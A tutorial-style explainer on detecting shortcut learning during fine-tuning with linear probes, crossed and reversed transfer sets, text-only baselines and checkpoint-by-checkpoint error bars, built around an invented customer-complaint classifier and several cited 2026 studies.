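# Telling a learned concept from a shortcut during fine-tuning: how to read probe, direction, behaviour and retention curves together

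## What a rising score can hide, and the four measurements that help

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for one task. For instance, a developer who wants a model to sort customer messages trains it on labelled messages until its answers match the labels, and tracks its progress with a score. That score can rise because the model has formed a representation of what the labels stand for, or because it has come to rely on a word or format that happens to accompany the right answer in those examples. A model that relies on the word fails when the word no longer accompanies the right answer. To find out which change has occurred, researchers have to look inside the model as well as at its answers, at several points during training.

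### Models, activations and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. The loss is a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. Fine-tuning, as *Fine-Tuned Language Models as Space Systems Controllers* (2025) explains, starts with the weights of an already trained model and adjusts them in the same way on new data. The loss depends only on the model's output and the desired output, so it doesn't measure how the model got from the text to its output.

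Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Each layer updates these lists. A list of 2,000 numbers is a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions, so activations have directions and distances between them. Researchers often measure activations at the last token of the prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that by this point the model has drawn on every earlier token, and that it computes its next word from the final layer's activation there.

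A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Saving one every 100 steps in a 1,000-step run gives ten checkpoints besides the starting model, and repeating a measurement on each gives a curve. The final measurement alone can mislead. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) tested a small model after every pass through the data and found that it lost much of its earlier behaviour at first and then recovered part of it, which a single test at the end would have missed.

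### Linear probes

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers: they take a reading at many places in the network and leave the network as it was. For a property with two values, such as "complaint" and "not a complaint", a linear probe computes

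p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h(x) is the activation for text x at the chosen layer, w is a vector with one weight for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. The product w · h(x) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If p(x) exceeds 0.5, the probe labels the text "complaint". With more than two classes, the formula is softmax(Wh + b), with one row of weights per class. In the simplest case, the probe's score on a set of texts is the share it classifies correctly. The vector w also gives the feature direction, the line in activation space along which the probe separates the two classes.

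Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples while the model's own weights stay fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that the resulting score depends on the model, the model's training data, the probe, and the probe's training data. Some of these can produce a high score without fine-tuning. Alain and Bengio placed probes on an untrained digit-recognition network, and its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A probe can also do well by memorising which words go with which label, a weakness that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes in describing the method. A probe score therefore means little until researchers compare it with the score on the starting model and the score on texts where the obvious words no longer help.

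### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. They first narrow the set of all possible rules to those that fit the training data, then to those that also fit new data drawn in the same way. Among the remaining rules, shortcuts fail on data that differ systematically from the training set, while the intended solution still works.

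Their toy example has a network tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the right rule. The researchers chose it, and in general someone has to decide which rule is intended before a test can check for it.

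Geirhos and colleagues collect similar cases from practice. A pneumonia detector had learned to recognise the hospital from marks on the X-ray, and used how common the disease was there to make its predictions. The language model BERT beat chance at picking out the right line of argument by detecting the word "not".

### The complaint example

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to recognise customer complaints, and 98% of the training texts are either complaints that contain the word "refund" or other texts that don't. The remaining 2% are either complaints without the word, such as one about a rude driver, or other texts with it, such as a thank-you note for a quick refund. The concept is "complaint". The word "refund" is a cue, a surface feature that goes with the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. This invented example is useful because the cue is obvious.

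The company sets aside 1,000 texts from the same collection and tests the model on them. A model that checks only for the word "refund" gets 980 right. A model that classifies each message by its content and is wrong 5% of the time gets 950. Held-out accuracy therefore ranks the shortcut above a fairly good grasp of the concept, and even a perfect grasp would score only two points higher than the shortcut. The company could measure accuracy on the 20 exceptions separately, but an estimate from 20 texts has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, and ordinary reporting averages them in with the other texts anyway.

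Training loss has the same weakness. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, averaged over the texts. A model that gives each of the two labels a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that gives 98% probability to the label the word suggests has a loss of −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02), or about 0.10. The cue alone can therefore cut the loss by about 86%, which looks like successful training on a chart.

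Real models behave much like this in experiments. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.2 1B to judge whether short texts were positive or negative. In some runs, Singh put negative training examples in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Without this formatting in training, the model reached 93.2% accuracy on ordinary text. When 99% of the training examples had the formatting, accuracy on ordinary text was 49.0%, about chance, while accuracy on test texts with the formatting was about 51 points higher. The experiments used a single random seed, so a repeat could give somewhat different figures, but a gap that large leaves little doubt that the model was relying on the formatting.

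### Healthy and shortcut acquisition

In healthy acquisition, the model forms a representation of the intended concept that also works where the cue is absent or misleading. In shortcut acquisition, it improves on the training distribution by relying on the cue. These are working labels, not established terms, and there appears to be no validated standard test for either. They mark the ends of a scale, and a single run can show both.

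Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, give the most detailed reason to think so. They trained small networks on strings of plus and minus ones, where one function of the string (the concept) determined the label and a simpler function (the cue) agreed with it at a rate they set. A simpler or more reliable cue slowed the learning of the concept, but with unlimited fresh data the networks eventually learned the concept perfectly, even at a cue strength of 0.99. The two functions ended up in separate groups of units. In some tasks the network learned both at the same time, and it kept the cue after it had fully learned the concept.

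*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds a clearer order. It proves, for a simplified mathematical model of training, that a cue which is both frequent and stronger than the concept is learned faster in the early stages. This is compatible with the results of Qiu and colleagues, because the proof concerns initial speed under particular conditions and they varied the conditions. For language models, Sun and Troitskii (2026) report in *Shortcuts in the Tail* that fine-tuning often brings in shortcuts along with knowledge of the task. They discarded the weaker components of the weight change from fine-tuning, which shrank the shortcut's effect by up to five times on one benchmark and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They call the evidence preliminary, but it is consistent with one training run adding both the shortcut and the task knowledge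 to the model in parts that can be at least partly separated.

The labels therefore describe a stretch of training better than a finished model. The complaint model might rely on the word "refund" for the first few hundred steps and then improve on texts without it, while "refund" stays easy to detect in its activations throughout.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

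Information is present in a model's activations if a probe can read it there. The model uses the information if changing it would change the output. Researchers long assumed that models use the information present in them, as Belinkov points out, but the probing procedure does not justify this assumption. One trains the model, extracts its activations and trains a probe on them, but never checks what the model does with them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, still urge caution about what anyone can conclude from the presence of information alone.

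Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show that a model can do without information that a probe can read from its activations. They trained very small, two-layer transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets, a task in which the correct answer depends on which bracket was opened last. Probes could read each position's nesting depth from the activations, but erasing the directions that carried this information did not reduce accuracy at all on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the model's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random connection. Further tests suggested that the erased information does play some part in steering attention, so the erasure result shows only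 that the model could do without it in the place where it was erased.

The evidence from language is mixed. Belinkov's review compares two experiments. In one, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. In the other, Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read very well, and the model's performance did not necessarily drop much. Singh found something similar for cues. When a speaker tag replaced capital letters as the cue, it was highly readable in the activations of Gemma 3 1B, another small model, yet the gap between test texts with and without the cue was about 15 points, compared with 39 for capitals.

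A low probe score also does not prove that the model isn't using the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that activations in the middle layers influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. The count was easy to read from activations in the last layer, but these had no such influence.

A complaint model may thus represent complaints well and still base its answer on the word "refund". *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning* (Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, 2025) reports something close to this in BERT after fine-tuning on sentence pairs. On examples where the model's outputs stayed near chance, the researchers could read the right answer from its activations well above chance.

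### The four measurements

The first measurement is the probe's score on two kinds of held-out text. The target score comes from examples drawn like the training data, where "refund" still goes with complaints. For the transfer score, the company has to write or select examples that carry the same concept without that cue. Comparing the two scores shows whether the probe can still read the concept when the word no longer predicts it.

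Direction stability is the degree to which the vector w keeps pointing the same way during fine-tuning. Researchers run the same labelled texts through successive checkpoints, fit a probe at each, and compute the cosine between the feature directions, cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁ · w₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖), which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two probes fitted to the same checkpoint on different samples of text already differ somewhat, so researchers compare the difference between checkpoints with that baseline. The cosine shows whether the model has settled on one way of representing what the probe detects, which may be the concept or the cue.

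Behavioural agreement is how often the probe's reading of a text matches the model's own answer to the same text, corrected for chance. Texts in which the cue and the concept disagree are the most informative, because on ordinary texts the probe and the output could both be following the word "refund". Agreement is consistent with the model using what the probe reads, but only an intervention on the activations can establish that it does.

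Retention similarity measures how much of the starting model remains intact after fine-tuning. It compares the activations or outputs of the starting and fine-tuned models on inputs unrelated to complaints, such as recipes or questions about geography. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a model that matches images with text. Retention similarity cannot show whether the model has learned the concept or the cue, since a model can learn the "refund" rule with hardly any change elsewhere.

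## Building target, transfer and retention sets

The four measurements depend on texts that must be chosen before fine-tuning starts. For the complaint model, the company needs a target set, a crossed set in which the word "refund" is uncorrelated with the label, a reversed set in which the word always predicts the wrong label, and a retention set of unrelated inputs. The company first writes a definition of the concept and lists the cues the model could use instead.

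### Naming the concept and listing the cues

A usable definition lets two people label the same text the same way. "The writer is unhappy" is too loose, since it would cover a customer who is grieving but isn't upset with the company. "The writer objects to something the company did or failed to do" is better, and it excludes a neutral question about the refund policy. The company can check the definition by having two people label 100 texts separately and reviewing any they label differently.

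Later measurements cannot correct a vague label. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) labelled eight subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, as knowledge-oriented and eight as reasoning-oriented, to test whether the activations of five language models distinguished the two groups. They acknowledge that the labels are only proxies, because a clinical or physics question can require both recall and inference. A probe could therefore predict the labels well without detecting any general difference between recall and reasoning.

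The list of cues should cover everything that differs between the classes other than the concept. The company can compare word counts, length, punctuation, capital letters and dates, and should also check where the texts came from. If the complaints arrived by email and the other texts through a web form, an email signature is a cue. Some cues are easy to overlook. In the exam questions, for example, the knowledge-oriented prompts averaged 179 tokens for one of the models and the reasoning-oriented ones 135.

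### Crossing the concept with the cue

One concept and one cue, each present or absent, give a grid of four cells. The table below shows how three sets of 1,000 texts each are divided among these cells, assuming that half the texts in each set are complaints.

| | Target set | Crossed set | Reversed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints with "refund" | 490 | 250 | 0 |
| Complaints without "refund" | 10 | 250 | 500 |
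| Other texts with "refund" | 10 | 250 | 500 |
| Other texts without "refund" | 490 | 250 | 0 |
| Score of a rule that reads only "refund" | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| Score of a model that reads the content and errs on 5% of texts in every cell | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Score of a model that follows the word on half the texts and reads the content perfectly on the rest | 99% | 75% | 50% |

Two numbers generate all the scores. Let A be the accuracy on texts where the word and the label agree, and D the accuracy on texts where they disagree. Then

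target score = 0.98A + 0.02D, crossed score = 0.5A + 0.5D, reversed score = D.

A − D measures how much the score depends on the cue. It is 1 for the rule that uses only the word "refund" and 0 for the model that uses the content. D barely affects the target score.

The crossed and reversed scores are most useful together. A reversed score of 50% could come from a model that guesses, or from one that follows the word half the time and answers correctly otherwise. The first model would score 50% on the crossed set, and the second would score 75%. A reversed score well below 50% is evidence that the model is following the word, since a model that had learned nothing would stay near chance. The company can draw the reversed set from the crossed set, because the word already disagrees with the label in half of the crossed texts.

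The reversed set is unsuitable for fitting a probe because the word still predicts the label perfectly, only in reverse. A probe could learn that texts without "refund" are complaints. Researchers who want to fit a separate probe on transfer data should use crossed texts and set some aside for scoring.

If 10 in every 1,000 messages are complaints without "refund", the company would have to go through 25,000 messages to collect 250. It could also write new texts or edit existing ones. The work grows with the number of cues, since three cues and the concept, each present or absent, give 16 cells. It takes less work to build a separate crossed set for each cue, keeping the other cues equally common in both classes.

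Adding a missing combination of label and shortcut to a test set can change what a probe score means. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether a small model's activations just before it answers a factual question predict whether the answer will be right. If the test set contains only easy questions about older facts and questions about events after the model's training data end, "right" nearly coincides with "old", and a probe could score well by detecting the date. Kazei added 153 questions about older but obscure facts, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony, and Qwen3-1.7B got about two thirds of them wrong. With the added questions included, it answered 47% of the 296 questions about older facts correctly, so knowing that a fact was old no longer predicted whether the answer would be right.

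Another cell stayed empty because all 147 of the model's refusals came on questions about recent events. Kazei therefore also compared refusals with wrong answers among the recent questions alone, so that the date no longer distinguished the two. Similarly, a company that could find no thank-you notes mentioning refunds could compare complaints with other texts among messages that lack the word "refund".

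In informal experiments reported in a forum post, researchers trained classifiers on one diagonal of such a grid and tested them on the other. For example, a model fine-tuned to separate Spanish code from English prose sorted the test texts, Spanish prose and English code, by language. The experiments covered 37 features in 663 pairs, and the researchers gave each feature a single strength score. Scores estimated from the other pairs predicted which feature the classifier would sort by in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes. Features that run through the whole text, such as the language, were among the strongest. Lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest, which suggests that a model trained to detect them is especially likely to learn a cue instead.

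Two of these results affect how to build test sets. The strengths for probes and for fine-tuned models were only weakly correlated, so a probe and a model can follow different features after training on the same texts. The way features were paired also sometimes changed which one the model learned. Training on confident, happy texts against hedged, sad ones taught the model mood, while confident, sad texts against hedged, happy ones taught it confidence. AI tools did much of this work, and the researcher who wrote it up thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, so the results are more useful for choosing which cues to check first than as settled findings.

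### What each kind of transfer tests

A crossed set removes the help of one cue. Other transfer sets change something broader about the texts and keep the concept fixed.

| What changes | Example | What a drop in score can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I want my money back" in place of "I want a refund" | Reliance on particular words |
| Template | A complaint that opens with a story instead of "I am writing to complain" | Reliance on stock phrases or sentence order |
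| Topic | Complaints about hotels after training on online orders | Reliance on particular products or situations |
| Format | A phone transcript in place of an email | Reliance on layout, length, capitals or punctuation |
| Language | A complaint in German after training on English | Reliance on English words and phrases |

Each change leaves the other cues in place. Suppose the model treats any talk of getting money back as a complaint. It would pass the wording test above, and probably the German test too if the German complaints also ask for money, but it would fail on a complaint about a rude driver. A model that relies on capital letters, as in Singh's experiments, could handle any change of wording and still fail once the capitals were removed. A low score in a new language can also occur because the starting model reads that language badly, so the company should check this first.

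Maruyama and Pace, in an exploratory forum report, showed that probe results can depend heavily on the choice of test set. They studied 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a language model whose developers publish copies from throughout training, from the random starting weights to the finished assistant. At each checkpoint they subtracted the mean activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful prompts and used the resulting direction as a probe. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

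On held-out prompts from the same two collections, AUROC was about 0.9 even near the random starting weights, before the model could have learned what harm is. A random network still gives different words different activations, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections with different vocabularies. Maruyama and Pace therefore suspected that the direction was picking up words, and they tried other test sets:

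- They had a language model rewrite the test prompts in new vocabulary. Early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but for violence and privacy violations it stayed close to its maximum.
- They used harmful and harmless prompts from other collections. AUROC was still unexpectedly high at some early checkpoints.
- They used pairs in which the harmless prompts were harmful ones with the harmful content replaced and the sentence structure kept. The random starting model now scored near chance, which Maruyama and Pace put at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 in an earlier version of the report, and the scores rose more steadily during training.
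- They used the same pairs after someone had also paraphrased the harmless prompts. High early scores came back.

Paraphrasing only one class of a transfer set creates a new cue, as in the last result, because the paraphrased texts have a style of their own. Both classes should go through the same rewriting. The vocabulary test may not have fully met this requirement, because the instructions for rewriting harmful prompts asked for the same average length and punctuation as the training prompts, and those for harmless prompts did not. That difference could account for some of the early scores that stayed high, though Maruyama and Pace did not test it.

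A probe's success on one new collection is weak evidence that it will work on another. Kazei fitted a probe for correct answers on each of three collections of factual questions and scored it, unchanged, on the other two. For Llama 3.2 3B, five of the six transfers beat the baseline of always guessing the more common outcome. For Gemma 2 2B, four of the six did, but both transfers to PopQA failed badly, one of them scoring 38.3% against a baseline of 80.2%. Some of that gap may come from the probe's threshold, since the share of correct answers differed between the collections. Someone who tested only on the other two collections would have concluded that the Gemma probe transferred.

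Some tasks have published transfer sets, such as HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which judging by shared words often gives the wrong answer. A company usually has to build one for its own concept.

### The text-only baseline

Even a careful transfer set may contain words that give the label away. A text-only baseline checks for this with a classifier that never sees the model's activations. The simplest version is a bag of words, a list of how often each word occurs in a text, with the order ignored. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) also gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. In its basic form, the weight of word t in text d is

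tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t)),

where tf(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts and df(t) is the number of texts that contain the word. A word that appears in every text gets a weight of ln 1 = 0. If "refund" appears once in a message and in 500 of 1,000 messages overall, its weight in that message is ln 2, or about 0.69. The classifier itself can have the same form as a linear probe, with these word weights in place of the activation h(x).

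The company fits this classifier on the same target texts as the probe and tests it, unchanged, on the transfer set. If it scores 52% on the crossed set while the probe scores 88%, word counts can't explain the probe's result. If it scores 85% instead, word counts could explain nearly all of that result, perhaps because words such as "broken" and "late" still go with complaints. The transfer score then can't rule out surface tokens, but this wouldn't prove that the model relies on them. A word like "disappointed" is also part of how people complain, so a model that had learned the concept of a complaint would use it too.

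A low bag-of-words baseline doesn't rule out a shortcut based on sentence order or synonyms, because a bag of words ignores that order and treats "refund" and "reimbursement" as unrelated. Researchers can add baselines that use length, punctuation or short strings of letters, and compare the probe with the strongest. Since none of these classifiers uses the model, their scores are the same at every checkpoint and appear as horizontal lines on a chart of the probe's scores. Control tasks, in which researchers train the probe on arbitrary labels, check the probe's capacity and don't replace a text-only baseline.

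The choice of baseline changed Kazei's conclusions. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correct answers reached 82.4%, 12.4 points above always guessing "incorrect". But a classifier given only simple features of the question, its subject area and its expected difficulty reached 80.0%, and the probe's 2.4-point margin over it is within the variation between test splits. The probe that separated refusals from wrong answers had a larger margin, at 89.4% against 82.0% for TF-IDF. For Llama on PopQA, the margin for correct answers averaged about 25 points. Small margins need particular caution because Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe. With shuffled labels, this choice alone produced a margin of 0.6 points on average and at least 1.3 points in 5% of cases.

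Each of these comparisons trained and tested the baseline on questions from the same collection. For the transfers between collections, Kazei also describes fitting a TF-IDF classifier on the same splits. If the probe transferred worse than this classifier, the activations would have added nothing transferable to what the question text already contained. Llama's successful transfers are encouraging, but the paper gives no scores for this control, so we don't know how well a word-based classifier would have done on the same questions.

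Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad took more care to make the comparison fair. A probe that takes thousands of numbers as input might beat a text classifier just because it has more inputs, so they reduced the activations and the text features to 64 numbers each. They also used the same type of classifier and the same splits for both. They measured macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The F1 score for a class combines how many of its examples the classifier finds with how often the classifier is right when it predicts that class. The text classifier scored 0.755, and the classifiers trained on activations from the five models scored between 0.773 and 0.825.

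The gain from activations was thus between 0.017 and 0.070. To test whether this could be chance, they relabelled the 16 subjects in all 12,870 ways that put eight in each group, and repeated the whole analysis each time. Gains at least as large as the real ones occurred in 18% to 44% of these relabellings, depending on the model, so none of the five gains was statistically significant. However, the method wasn't very sensitive, and it missed an artificial signal planted in the data even at the largest size they tried. The experiment gives no good evidence that activations add anything to the prompt text here, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

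### The retention set

For the complaint model, the retention set should contain no customer messages, no requests to classify anything, and no use of the word "refund". Besides recipes and geography questions, it could include arithmetic, short stories and computer code. Fine-tuning might disturb the model's arithmetic without affecting its cooking advice, so a mixture is safer than a single type, and the company should score each type separately.

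The company must run the same inputs through every checkpoint, with the same wording and settings, and should save the starting model's activations and outputs on them before training begins. The similarity measures will compare later checkpoints with these saved results, so the inputs don't need labels. A small extra set of unrelated texts that do contain the cue, such as news items about tax refunds, can show whether fine-tuning changed how the model handles that word elsewhere. The company should score this set separately, because a change there is weak evidence of a change in the model as a whole.

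### Keeping the sets apart

An example no longer tests transfer once it is in the fine-tuning data. If the company adds 500 complaints without "refund" to the training data to correct the shortcut, a crossed set built around that word becomes much more like the training data, so a good score on it is weaker evidence that the model has the concept. The company would need a new transfer set that differs from the enlarged training data in some other way, such as topic or format.

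Using the transfer set to make decisions is a less visible form of leakage. Suppose the company saves ten checkpoints, tests each on 200 fresh crossed texts, and keeps the best. If all ten models were guessing, each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the best of the ten would average around 55%. Scores from successive checkpoints on the same texts are usually correlated, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. Choosing a layer, a learning rate or a stopping point by the transfer score inflates the score in the same way. The usual remedy is to split the transfer texts into a development part, used for these choices, and a final part that nobody scores until the choices are made.

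Random splitting is not enough if the texts come in families. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad showed this with a deliberately meaningless label, which divided 16 exam subjects by alphabetical order. A probe on one of the models scored 0.802 when questions from every subject appeared in both the training and test data, but 0.574 when whole subjects were kept out of the training data. In the first case, the probe could recognise a subject and reuse its label, even though no common property linked the subjects in each group. Kazei's questions carry a similar risk, because they came from 21 templated files and an automated check found 63 groups of near-duplicates among the 400 questions about recent events. Kazei points out that this repetition helps the text-only baselines at least as much as the probe.

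The company should therefore split its messages by customer, template or incident, so that two messages about the same late parcel never end up on opposite sides of the split. If it makes transfer texts by editing real messages, it must also keep each original on the same side as all its edited versions.

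## Fitting and scoring probes at each checkpoint

Once the test sets are ready, the company can fine-tune the model and fit probes to the saved checkpoints. What the resulting curves mean depends on two choices. The first is whether to fit a probe at one checkpoint and reuse it at later ones (a frozen probe) or fit a new probe at every checkpoint (a refitted probe). The second is whether to score the transfer texts with a probe fitted on target texts (same-probe transfer) or with one fitted on other transfer texts (own-probe transfer).

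### The four combinations

The transfer set in this table is the crossed set, in which "refund" is equally common in complaints and other texts.

| Combination | Data for fitting the probe | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted, same-probe | Target texts, at each checkpoint | Does a rule that fits training-like texts at this checkpoint also work where "refund" doesn't help? |
| Refitted, own-probe | Crossed texts, at each checkpoint | Can a linear probe read the concept at this checkpoint at all? |
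| Frozen, same-probe | Target texts, at one checkpoint | Does the rule found at that checkpoint still work later, without the help of "refund"? |
| Frozen, own-probe | Crossed texts, at one checkpoint | Can a probe still read the concept in the same place as before? |

Suppose that at step 500, own-probe transfer is 90% and same-probe transfer is 55%, both with refitted probes. The activations contain enough information to recognise complaints without the word "refund", but the probe fitted on target texts didn't learn to use it. The probe itself may have learned the shortcut, because the word gives the right label for 98% of its training texts, so this result doesn't prove that the model relies on "refund".

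A frozen probe can fail even though the information is still there, because fine-tuning may have moved the representation. In a two-dimensional example, suppose that at step 200 complaints lie near (2, 0) and other texts near (−2, 0), so a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 separates them perfectly. By step 600, complaints lie near (0, 2) and other texts near (0, −2). The old probe now computes a value close to 0 for every text, and its accuracy falls to about 50%. A refitted probe would find w = (0, 1) and score 100%. If the refitted score had fallen too, the concept would have become harder for a linear probe to read.

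A uniform shift has a similar effect. If complaints had instead moved to (5, 0) and other texts to (1, 0), the old probe would label every text a complaint and again score 50% on a balanced set. It would still give every complaint a higher value than every other text, so its AUROC would be 1. Reporting AUROC next to accuracy therefore shows whether a frozen probe can no longer separate complaints from other texts or only has its threshold in the wrong place.

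The checkpoint on which the company fits a frozen probe also affects what the probe can show. A probe fitted on the untuned model can show whether the model's original way of representing complaints survives fine-tuning. A probe fitted on the final model and applied to earlier checkpoints can show when the final way of representing them appeared.

Frozen probes also save time. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, had language models answer benchmark questions several times, then trained probes to predict the share of correct answers from the models' activations. Reusing a probe at later checkpoints cut evaluation time from about an hour to about three minutes, and they report that probes trained on earlier checkpoints predicted later performance reasonably well. However, their best probe was a small transformer that reads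 many layers, which reached an average AUROC of 0.79 at one checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B, against 0.58 for a linear probe. The probes also predicted success on a task, so the results are limited evidence of how long a frozen linear probe for a concept like "complaint" would remain usable.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

Scores from different checkpoints are comparable only if nothing but the model changes. Before looking at any curve, the company should fix the texts, the split between fitting and scoring, the token position, the layer, and the method for setting the probe's regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorisation.

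The token position can affect how easily a probe detects the cue. Some researchers use the activation at the last token, and others average the activations over all tokens. The average includes the activation at the word "refund" itself, which probably makes the cue easier to detect.

The company should choose the layer once, on the development part of the transfer texts, because picking the best layer again at each checkpoint inflates the scores. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) illustrates this in an appendix on probes for six kinds of moral content in OLMo-2 1B, a small language model with public checkpoints. Each probe was scored on only 16 examples. Before any training, the best of the model's 16 layers scored between 62.5% and 75%, depending on the kind of content. If the probes' answers had been random and independent across layers, the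 best layer would still have averaged about 72%, so these scores are no evidence that the untrained model represented morality.

Which layer scores best is unreliable too. In the larger Olmo 3 7B, probe accuracy was highest at layer 19 around the middle of pretraining and at layer 10 at the end. Many layers were close to 100% by then, so Reblitz-Richardson concludes only that the peak was somewhere in the middle of the network.

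Every curve should start with the untuned model as checkpoint zero. If a refitted probe already scores 88% there, a score of 90% after fine-tuning is a gain of only two points.

### Small training sets and regularisation

The way researchers train a probe can change its score more than fine-tuning does. In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) fitted two probes to identical activations from E5-base-v2, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers for search. The probes sorted bank customers' questions into the 77 categories of the Banking77 dataset. One scored 63.5% with 2,000 training examples and a fixed regularisation setting. The other scored 92.05% with 10,000 examples and a setting chosen by cross-validation, which means trying several settings and keeping the one that works best on held-out parts of the training data.

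The weaker probe also produced a misleading curve. When Tonmoy fine-tuned E5 on search queries for 50 passes through the data, the weaker probe's score on the banking questions rose from 63.5% to about 78%, while the stronger probe's score stayed at about 93%. Anyone using only the weaker probe would have concluded that fine-tuning on search data had greatly improved the model's representation of banking questions.

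*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports that a part-of-speech probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 72% when its training data was cut to 1/64 of the full size. The regularisation changed at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to either change alone. The comparison covers one model and one dataset, and the drop may be much smaller with others. The paper is a single-author manuscript, dated 12 May 2026 and posted on the author's website, and it names no journal or conference.

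A fixed regularisation setting can also distort a curve if fine-tuning changes the size of the activations. A common penalty adds λ‖w‖² to the probe's loss, where w is the probe's weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. If fine-tuning doubles every activation, weights half as large give the same predictions with a quarter of the penalty. The probe can then fit its training texts more closely, and its score may rise even though the activations hold no new information.

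Tonmoy recommends using all the available training data and choosing the regularisation strength λ by cross-validation. The company can still fix its procedure in advance by fixing the rule for choosing λ instead of its value. It can also divide the activations by their typical size at each checkpoint, but for a frozen probe it has to decide beforehand whether to do so, since rescaling partly refits the probe. To check quickly whether the probe has enough data, the company can fit it on half the training texts and then on all of them. A clear rise in the probe's score suggests that it still has too little data.

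Stopping a probe's training too early can also produce a negative R² even when its predictions correlate strongly with the correct values. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The same study that tested part-of-speech probes also trained probes to predict how common a word is, on a logarithmic scale with an average of −6.93. When the researchers centred the activations but not these target values, only the probe's constant b could supply the average. But b could change by only about 0.001 per training step, or about 1.46 in total, so it never reached −6.93. In one model, the probes' R² was −2.99 even though the correlation between predictions and correct values was 0.91. Subtracting the average from the targets before training raised R² to 0.83 and hardly changed the correlation.

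### Error bars

An accuracy of p on n independent texts has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For an accuracy of 0.80, the standard error is √(0.16 / 100) = 0.040 on 100 texts and √(0.16 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013 on 1,000. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 0.72 to 0.88 with 100 texts and from 0.775 to 0.825 with 1,000. If the company scored two checkpoints on different sets of 100 texts, their accuracies would have to differ by about 11 points for it to distinguish the difference from chance. With 1,000 texts each, about 3.5 points would be enough.

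Scoring both checkpoints on the same texts is usually more precise, because only the texts on which they differ matter. If the later checkpoint alone is right on B texts and the earlier one alone is right on C, the difference in accuracy is (B − C)/n, and its standard error is

√(B + C − (B − C)² / n) / n.

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 texts rises from 0.80 to 0.83 because the probe newly gets 50 texts right (B = 50) and newly gets 20 wrong (C = 20). The standard error of the gain is about 0.008, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.014 to 0.046. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 0.017, and the interval would include zero.

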